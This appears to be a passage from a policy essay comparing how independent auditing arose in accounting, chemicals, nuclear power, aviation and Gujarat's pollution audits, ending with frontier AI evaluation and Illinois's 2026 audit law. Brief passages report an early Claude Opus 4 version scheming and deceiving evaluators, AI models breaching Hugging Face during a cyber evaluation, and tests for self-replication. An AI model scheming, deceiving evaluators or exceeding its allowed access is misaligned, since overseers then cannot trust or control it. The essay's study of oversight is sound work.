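A few exceptions show that independent checking can come without a crisis, but not how often it does. The people who collected these examples were looking for reforms that happened without disasters, so they had no reason to include the many years without a disaster in which reformers achieved nothing.

Lists of disasters have a similar problem. They usually start from a famous reform and look back for its cause, which leaves out every disaster that changed nothing. Suppose a historian divides the past of several industries into 100 five-year periods and finds the following (the numbers are invented):

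| | Periods | Reforms | Share of periods with a reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a disaster | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Without a disaster | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 16% |

As the last column shows, reform was twice as likely in periods with a disaster (20%) as in periods without one (10%), but 48 of the 60 periods with a disaster still produced no reform. Studying only the reforms would make disasters seem closer to essential than they are. Three quarters of the reforms (12 of 16) came in a period with a disaster, but 60% of all periods had one, so about 60% of reforms would fall in those periods even if disasters had no effect.

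The result also depends on what counts as a disaster, since old industries nearly always have some accident to cite. Suppose a second historian counts near misses too, and so moves 30 of the 40 quiet periods, with three of their four reforms, into the first row. Now 15 of the 16 reforms (94%) follow a crisis, which looks like stronger evidence. But the reform rate is now about 17% in periods with a crisis (15 of 90) and 10% in the others (1 of 10), a smaller difference than before.

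The disasters might not have caused even the doubling in the original table. A fast-growing industry tends to have more accidents and also to attract more attention from legislators. The growth in American air traffic, for example, might have led Congress to reorganise aviation in the late 1950s even without the collisions.

The error can also go the other way. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, notes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because people need time to work out what went wrong and then to write and carry out new policies. Five-year periods would therefore put some late responses in the wrong row. If two of the four "quiet" reforms were delayed responses to earlier disasters, the figures would be 14 reforms for 60 periods with a disaster (23%) and 2 for 40 without (5%).

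A good test would therefore need a definition of disaster fixed in advance, a full list of disasters whether or not reform followed, a reasonable allowance for delay between disaster and reform, and a record of failed attempts at reform. None of the histories of drugs, aviation, oil or nuclear power cited in the debate about AI comes close to meeting these requirements.

### Disasters that changed little

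The most relevant comparative study is *Policy Shock*, a book on how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Its editors, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), explain in the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow, because they wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis rather than whether it does. The book therefore does not settle how often disasters lead to reform.

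They say some crises produce no significant change in regulation, and suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples. They also say some changes come without a crisis, such as the American programme to reduce acid rain that Congress created in 1990. They repeat Carpenter and Sin's complaint that the link between crises and regulation is so widely accepted that it remains "virtually unexamined in empirical and historical analyses".

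The book adds that the governments that did something responded in different ways. At one extreme, some made cosmetic changes to disguise inaction. Others strengthened incentives, required more openness, tightened standards or reorganised the agencies in charge. Only some of these changes would make a checker more independent.

Balleisen's 2014 presentation of the project lists several factors that help separate significant change from cosmetic change. One is how much work the government had already put into reforms that had stalled, which fits Kingdon's theory and the history of the drug laws. The severity of the harm also matters, as does whether the story has clear villains and victims. People also have to believe that the crisis has implications for them. A disaster abroad, or in a technology that seems different from their own, is easier to dismiss. Several crises in a row can have more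 effect than one, partly because they keep up the pressure and partly because they give officials more chances to learn.

Balleisen listed Deepwater Horizon, with a question mark, as a case of limited or cosmetic change. That seems fair, because the reform left rig inspectors in the same department as the officials who sold leases.

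## Whether independence lasts, and whether voluntary checks grow into it

People who think a crisis is necessary tend to stop their account when a law passes, as if the checkers would then stay independent. People who trust early norms expect voluntary checks to grow stricter as an industry gets used to them. American accounting is a good test of both expectations because it had a voluntary overseer for 25 years and has now had a statutory one for almost as long.

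### The accountants' own overseer

Since the 1930s, American law has required public companies to have outside accountants audit their financial statements, but the companies have hired and paid those accountants themselves. In the 1970s the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt, and Senate hearings revealed that companies had hidden foreign bribes from their auditors. Another Senate inquiry then considered whether the government should regulate the profession. In response to these scandals, the profession's trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, offered a voluntary alternative in 1977. Accounting firms would review one another's procedures, and a new Public Oversight Board would watch the reviews on the public's behalf.

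Charles Bowsher, the board's last chairman, told Congress in March 2002 that the early reviews had brought major improvements at large and small firms. His account supports starting with voluntary checks. But the arrangement had obvious weaknesses from the beginning. In 1978 John Burton, a former chief accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned that people would see the reviews as "mutual back scratching".

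The accounting firms paid for the board through a section of their institute. According to Bowsher, that section once cut off the board's funding to restrict its activities, and the board never completed its reviews of whether the firms were following independence rules. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that the board alone decide its budget. Instead, the board's new charter capped the budget at $5.2 million, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which investigates for Congress. The board could get more money if the need arose, according to its last annual report (Public Oversight Board, 2002), but it would have had to ask for it.

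The profession's investigators couldn't issue subpoenas and didn't normally see the working papers of an audit under suspicion. When the firms reviewed one another, they also left out any audit already facing an investigation or lawsuit, which excluded many of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

So the voluntary scheme didn't grow into an independent one. After 23 years, its supporters were still asking for control of its budget. Bowsher recalled that in August 2000 neither the board nor the expert panel thought Congress was likely to create a statutory overseer.

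### Enron, WorldCom and the 2002 Act

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after overstating its profits by about $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting. Andersen earned roughly $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Raji and colleagues report a widespread view that Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the reckless accounting.

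The first official response was another deal with the profession. On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new overseer, which the SEC had negotiated privately with the institute and the five largest accounting firms. They hadn't consulted the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the board voted unanimously to shut down. Bowsher (2002) wrote to Pitt that its members "felt we had no other recourse".

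Congress might have settled for something like Pitt's plan. The House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill in April. In May, GAO's *Accounting Profession* (2002) called the profession's self-regulation "broken" and urged the government to create a new body. In June, a Senate committee approved a stronger bill. A week later, the telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted it had wrongly accounted for $3.8 billion of costs. The full Senate passed the stronger bill 97–0 within three weeks, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on 30 July.

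The Enron scandal put reform on the agenda, but the WorldCom scandal seems to have determined how strong it would be. This fits the theory of reform windows, since the Senate bill was ready when the second scandal broke. It also suggests that a crisis does not automatically produce strong reform. If the WorldCom fraud had stayed hidden until the autumn, the new overseer might have looked much more like the one Pitt proposed.

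The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline accounting firms. It is much less dependent on the profession than the old board was:

| Test | Public Oversight Board, 1977–2002 | PCAOB, since 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | The board itself, latterly from a nominating committee's list | The SEC |
| Payment | Accounting firms, which could stop paying | A compulsory fee, mostly on public companies |
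| Access | Depended on the firms' cooperation | Firms must hand over working papers or risk losing the right to audit |
| Publication | Public reports on reviews told readers little | Inspection reports are public, but criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if it fixes them within a year |
| Termination | Firms could starve it of money | Congress can abolish it, and the SEC can dismiss its members |
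| Duty to act | Weak and slow discipline | Can fine firms and bar them from auditing |

These improvements concern the people who check the auditors, but the auditors are still paid by the companies they audit. The Act moved the hiring decision from a company's managers to a committee of its outside directors, stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of each audit to rotate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that three former SEC chairmen had wanted companies to change their auditors periodically. Congress left that out. The PCAOB revived the idea in 2011, but gave up after the House voted 321–62 to forbid it two years later. Audit firms and their clients were still following the issue more than a decade after Enron.

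The new board has probably improved audits all the same. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did higher-quality work than those it could not, who were typically abroad. Firms took the inspections seriously. In 2018 prosecutors accused former KPMG partners of using leaked information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. But PCAOB inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but they are still high for a reform that was then over 20 years old.

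The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI could likewise catch bad auditors. But if AI developers still chose and paid their auditors, it would have no power to remove the resulting conflict of interest.

### The objection to law made in haste

The best-known attack on the Act is *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), by Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale. Romano argued that a frightened Congress, with an election coming, had adopted ideas that advocates had promoted for years, without paying much attention to research on whether they worked. One of Romano's examples was the ban on consulting, because most studies at the time had found no link between consulting fees and worse audits. Romano wanted companies to be free to opt out of such rules, and later proposed that emergency financial laws expire unless Congress reviewed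 and renewed them.

In a crisis, a proposal gets through because it is ready, and it may be ready because its supporters stopped questioning it long ago. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make good use of a crisis.

Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that the research supported the Act more strongly than Romano had acknowledged. John Coffee, of Columbia Law School, gave a more political answer in 2012. Drawing on Olson's theory of groups, he argued that investors rarely win reforms except after a crash, while companies stay organised after everyone else has lost interest. A law that expired automatically would therefore give companies a new chance to kill it when few people were watching.

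Coffee's argument about timing is persuasive, and the House vote on changing auditors fits it, but the argument doesn't show that the rules themselves were good. The later evidence on consulting is mixed but leans against Romano. Raji and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them in future, and another study that found no such effect on expert reports about takeovers. But Romano mainly criticized the Act's rules on how companies govern themselves. The new oversight board, the part of the Act most relevant to independence, had a stronger basis, because Bowsher's board had just spent years learning first-hand what a weak overseer lacked.

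The new board had a hurried start. After allegations that someone had withheld relevant information, GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002) examined how a divided SEC had appointed the first members that October. The first chairman, William Webster, resigned within weeks, after reports that he had headed the audit committee of a company accused of fraud.

### The oversight board since 2002

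The PCAOB's independence from accounting firms has lasted better than its independence from politicians. The Act let the SEC dismiss members only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010 because the SEC's commissioners were also protected from dismissal, and the two layers together left the President with too little control. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, and the SEC's new chairman asked the next PCAOB chair, Erica Williams, to resign in 2025. Both events followed a change of administration.

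Also in 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian advised that it didn't belong in a budget bill. The PCAOB kept its legal powers but entered 2026 with a smaller budget, and the SEC appointed mostly new members to it early that year.

Abolishing the PCAOB would not have returned auditors to self-regulation, since the SEC is a regulator with wide powers. The PCAOB's critics also had reasonable arguments about cost and duplication. But the episode shows that an oversight body created by statute can lose its leaders and nearly be abolished without any scandal about its work. In 2002 Bowsher's board had proposed an overseer whose members could be removed only by a two-thirds vote of their colleagues. Given the 2010 decision, the courts might well have rejected that protection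 too.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

A crisis can also lead an industry to regulate itself. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans did not distinguish much between chemical companies, and by 1990 only 14% had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the American industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

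The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices, but it set no target for how much pollution a company had to cut. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

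The main test of whether it worked came in 2000 from King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used reports of toxic emissions that federal law requires from factories, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme. King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much pollution one would expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry that year:

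relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

Companies whose plants had high scores, meaning they were dirty for their size and type of business, were more likely to be in the programme from the start. This may have been innocent, since companies with bad records had the most to learn. But members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had made members better, though they were cautious about saying it had made them worse, because the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for the fixed characteristics of each company or plant.

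The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members did worse than non-members, so it would have been misleading for an association to cite the overall decline as proof of success. The members' worse results could still have an innocent explanation. They might have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, or already made the easy cuts.

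Routine emissions may also be the wrong measure for a programme that began with intense public anger over an accident. Of two later studies by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, one found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants, and the other found that membership made accidents considerably less likely. Members had a strong interest in preventing another Bhopal, which everyone would notice, and much less interest in reducing small emissions that few people would trace to them.

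Responsible Care did become stricter. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing has called the growth of compulsory auditing "remarkable" for a programme that may have begun as a way to head off regulation. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report said that his research with Lenox had played a direct role in the improvement.

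So this voluntary check did mature, at least in part, but it took well over a decade and a law helped. King and Lenox could expose the programme only because Congress had made every sizeable factory report its emissions. They say such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Members also still hire the firms that certify them, so the change brought in outsiders who are not structurally independent.

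### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's inspectors

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees judged INPO a great success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the risk the companies shared after the accident. Another meltdown anywhere could have closed every reactor in the country, so each company had good reason to care how the worst plant was run.

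INPO's inspection teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, spend weeks at a plant and then grade it. INPO announced the grades in front of the industry's chief executives, and a company with bad grades could also pay more for insurance. Regulators shut Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant after finding operators asleep. INPO wrote to the company's directors in the late 1980s, blaming its management, and senior executives soon left.

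Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the years after INPO began work. The government was tightening its own rules at the same time, and operators were gaining experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO also failed to notice a large cavity that acid had eaten in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found it in 2002, and the government's inspectors had missed it too.

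Several differences help explain why INPO seems to have worked better than early Responsible Care. INPO inspected plants itself, while chemical companies graded themselves. It dealt with a few dozen companies, most of which had local monopolies and could share what they knew without losing customers. Most importantly, it had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and which could close a plant if its owner ignored a critical INPO report. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

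King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". We can't tell from two industries which of INPO's advantages mattered most, but its inspections probably wouldn't have had the same effect without the Commission. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely for the same customers.

INPO isn't structurally independent either. The companies it inspects pay for it and govern it, and it keeps its plant reports confidential. A campaign group sued for reports that INPO had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and lost in 1992. Rees thought the secrecy encouraged companies to be candid. The secrecy also means that people living near a reactor have to trust the inspectors to do a good job. INPO is evidence that a voluntary check can be useful for decades without growing into an independent one.

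### Delegation to Boeing

A public regulator can also lose independence gradually, without anyone repealing the law that created it. The FAA has always relied on manufacturers' engineers to help certify aircraft. For many years it appointed those engineers itself, and although Boeing paid the ones at its plants, they dealt directly with FAA staff. Under a system that the FAA adopted in 2005 and Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually worked under this system, while the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50.

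The FAA had understandable reasons to delegate. It didn't have enough specialists to examine every part of a modern airliner, and both Congress and the industry wanted faster approvals. It also delegated more as each project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, and had delegated 79 (91%) by November 2016.

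The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. It did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2012 Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing engineers who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

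The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these engineers. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Many of them were probably conscientious, but they were employed and managed by Boeing, which was in a hurry to catch up with Airbus.

On 5 October 2018, just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash, President Trump signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more. Congress reversed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each engineer a manufacturer selects for delegated work and appoint advisers who can talk to these engineers without going through their managers. The Act also penalizes managers who interfere. Before delegating approval of a critical feature, the FAA must itself examine the assumptions about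 how pilots will react.

The new law restored some of the FAA's control over who checks Boeing's work and made it easier for those people to report problems, but Boeing still employs and pays them. In February 2024, a panel set up under the law reported that some of these employees still feared retaliation. In 2019 the FAA also took back the job of issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again.

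Crises did not secure lasting independence in aviation oversight. Despite disasters and decades of experience, a powerful regulator still handed much of its work back to the industry. Each transfer of work was a sensible response to a shortage of experts. AI evaluators face a worse shortage, so any body that oversees them will be tempted to do the same.

### The Gujarat experiment

Many things changed at once in all these histories, which weakens them as evidence. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to isolating the effect of the terms an auditor works under.

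Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court has required factories that could cause serious pollution to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet Duflo and colleagues found that factories were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The low price strongly suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

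Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to try something different. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
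3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

To calculate the bonus, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the engineers' reading and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much readings normally vary. They averaged these gaps for water and for air, and then took the mean of the two:

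gap = (average water gap + average air gap) / 2.

A gap of zero meant the readings agreed. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee was still 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors' figures were usually just below the limit, where they would attract the least attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut this by around 80%, to about 5%.

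Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This is strong, direct evidence that the terms an auditor works under can matter more than the auditor's character.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network that ran the project. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because plants responded to honest audits only when the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the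 limit.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. The bonus seems to have helped, since reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules when the bonus began, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also thought the changes depended on one another. A higher fee alone would just give more money to an auditor who was inventing readings. Two years may also be too short for factories to find ways to corrupt the new system, such as bribing the engineers who repeat the readings.

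### Reform without a disaster in Gujarat

According to J-PAL, the Gujarat regulator approached researchers in 2009 because it believed its audits were unreliable. No industrial disaster in the state prompted the reform. Duflo and colleagues knew of no earlier reform in any field that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, and they did not count the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron, as an exception. The state pollution board, working with a research grant, went further than that Act in changing who hires and pays the auditor.

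The regulator was under pressure, though. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, credits the courts' long involvement, citizens' activism against pollution and a general agreement that the audits were failing. Manufacturers had sued to end the audits, complaining that the regulator never acted on the reports. In 2010 the High Court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to use them, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). India passed its main environmental law in 1986 because of the Bhopal disaster, which supports the crisis theory as an account of where the regulator's powers came from, but doesn't explain why Gujarat changed its auditors' terms a quarter of a century later.

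A willing regulator could make this change because the audits were already compulsory. A factory that disliked its new auditor still had to submit an audit or face closure. An AI evaluator working by invitation has no such backing, so a developer could respond to random assignment by withdrawing the invitation.

In 2015 Gujarat extended much of the new system to the whole state, and software now assigns the auditors. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says that the new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. Factories pay for their audits again, but the price is fixed and they don't choose the auditor. Auditors therefore lose most of their reason to please the factory, even though it still pays them.

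The idea has since spread beyond Gujarat. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing companies with which they have financial or family ties. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest that payment can create. They leave fees to any guidelines the central government may issue. If those guidelines let factories negotiate the price, an auditor will again have something to gain by pleasing the factory.

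## AI evaluation before the incidents of summer 2026

Gujarat could change its auditors' terms because it already required factories to submit audits. No American state required similar audits of AI developers until July 2026, when Illinois enacted a requirement that takes effect in 2028. Before then, outsiders examined frontier models mainly because the companies let them. The years from 2023 to mid-2026 are therefore a reasonable test of norms set before a crisis. Governments, non-profits and developers all tried to set up outside checks when AI had not yet caused a disaster on the scale of thalidomide or Fukushima.

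### Access by invitation

In early 2023, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave a small non-profit team that later became METR access to early versions of it. The team tested whether the model could copy itself onto other computers and acquire money without human help. The model failed, but the team did not have the version that OpenAI released.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that their own staff and outside experts would test new models before release. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November, and Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test frontier models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before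 and after release.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term, in January 2025. The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept testing models under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its voluntary agreements with AI companies outlasted the order, perhaps because they also gave the companies free expert testing.

Outside tests sometimes produced findings that were awkward for developers. Apollo Research, a British group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in May 2025 alongside the finished model, which it had trained further and judged safe enough to sell. Apollo had no power to stop the release, and readers had to rely mainly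 on Anthropic's own assessment that the finished model was better.

In October 2025, METR reviewed an unredacted report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe through sabotage. METR broadly accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. Until then, most evaluators had measured what a model could do rather than checking a company's own argument about risk. METR took no fee from AI companies for its evaluations, though it used free access and computing credits.

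Other experiments that year were less independent. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A competitor has little reason to be lenient, but each company also knew that the other was about to report on it.

Evaluators also began to organise. By the end of 2025 several groups had set up the AI Evaluator Forum, which later published the open letter on embedded evaluators. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier developers. Brundage was also lead author of the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, which came out the same month.

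### What outsiders could see at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues examined outside assessment in December 2025 and found that most of it fell far short of METR's review. Most evaluators had the same access as the public. A few had earlier or greater access, and government institutes had begun to see internal documents and the models' written reasoning. Developers usually set the terms in confidential contracts, written separately for each evaluator, so regulators could rarely see them. When developers published reports on new models, they often left out how outsiders had tested the models and sometimes did not name the outsiders.

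The tests also covered systems only as they were at the time. Companies frequently updated their systems without inviting evaluators back, and a product's risks can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose Birch tests Alder's model in March, when it can only answer questions. In April, Alder lets the same model browse the web and run programs. Birch's report still describes the March product accurately, but it will mislead a customer who reads it in May.

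An evaluator who looks at only one product can also miss a riskier one. Developers keep many versions of their models, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, so a favorable report on the flagship product is weak evidence about the company as a whole.

To describe how much confidence an audit can justify, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible in January 2026? |
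|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from the outside, plus a few internal documents | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, records of past incidents, and staff from several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any other area of concern | No |
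| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and management, in enough depth to catch deliberate deception | No |

The levels differ largely in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Alder might give Birch a safer model to test than the one it sells. At AAL-1, Birch would largely rely on Alder's assurance that it had not done so. At AAL-2, Birch would check whether statistical patterns in the two models' answers matched. At AAL-4, Birch would assume that Alder might be trying to fool it.

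Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and counted METR's review among the first audits to reach it. They recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Three years of voluntary effort had therefore produced a few examples of the lowest level. Staff of METR, Apollo and the insurer AIUC co-wrote the paper, and they stood to gain from more auditing. But they also knew unusually well what developers let outsiders see, and they were criticising arrangements in which some of their own organisations took part.

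The levels measure the depth of an audit more than its independence. In principle, a developer could choose and pay an auditor, show it everything at AAL-3, and drop it after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues wanted separate safeguards against this, such as standard contracts and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

Evaluation practice in late 2025 was weak on most of the six tests. Developers chose which evaluators to invite, decided what they could see, and could decline to invite them again. Some evaluators had independent funding or a right to publish, but nobody had to act on what they found. Early norms had produced skilled evaluators and some useful precedents, but developers still made these decisions.

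### The first laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026. OpenAI and much of the industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which left out the audits. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators. A company that used none could probably say so and still comply.

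New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar, but accounts differ on whether it requires any audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that New York required a single audit when a company first became large enough for the law to apply. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that Illinois's audit duty has no equivalent in New York or California. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also calls Illinois the first state to require outside audits. The law firms are probably right, since identifying such duties is their job.

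The European Union went further in some respects with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Act requires developers to evaluate the models that pose the greatest risks, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Companies that sign the July 2025 code of practice are expected to use outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves. They can skip outside evaluation if they find no qualified assessor or if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe.

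The Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. The developer would then choose neither the evaluator nor the terms of access. On paper, this provision comes closer to structural independence than anything else in these laws. But the Commission's main powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2026, so they were untested when the summer's incidents began.

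### How Illinois passed its audit law

Illinois adopted the annual audit requirement that California had dropped. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records the dates. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of the amendments that turned an existing bill, SB 315, into a frontier AI law. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

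The incident that drew the most attention that summer can't explain the law, because it became public after the bill was signed. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had reported the breach the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The legislature had finished voting about seven weeks before the public heard of the breach, and Pritzker had signed the bill about a week before.

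The sponsors' arguments in May were mostly about the future. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* quotes Edly-Allen saying the bill would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The statement mentions no incident. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, spoke of the most catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to Schweikert (2026) in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Edly-Allen also said legislators could not repeat the hands-off approach they had taken to social media, so regret about that approach was some of the motive.

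Dougherty reports that at the signing in July, Didech cited a mass shooting, which Didech called the first inspired by AI, and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. Didech also alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. These remarks came almost six weeks after the House vote, but Didech may well have had the same events in mind in May.

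Senators also heard about safety test results. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that helped shape the bill, testified that three leading developers had reported that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Kingdon's theory suggests that such findings usually need a visible event to get policymakers' attention. In Illinois they seem to have had some influence without one, or at least without one as dramatic as the elixir deaths.

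House staff and legislators also looked into whether anyone could carry out the audits. Didech said they found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms, and so felt "comfortable keeping it in the bill". This is direct evidence for the soft-law argument, because the existing evaluators' voluntary work had made a legal requirement look practical.

### Why the companies agreed

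OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Both companies wanted a single federal law, but Congress had not passed one. They preferred similar laws in California, New York and Illinois to many different state rules. Legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice.

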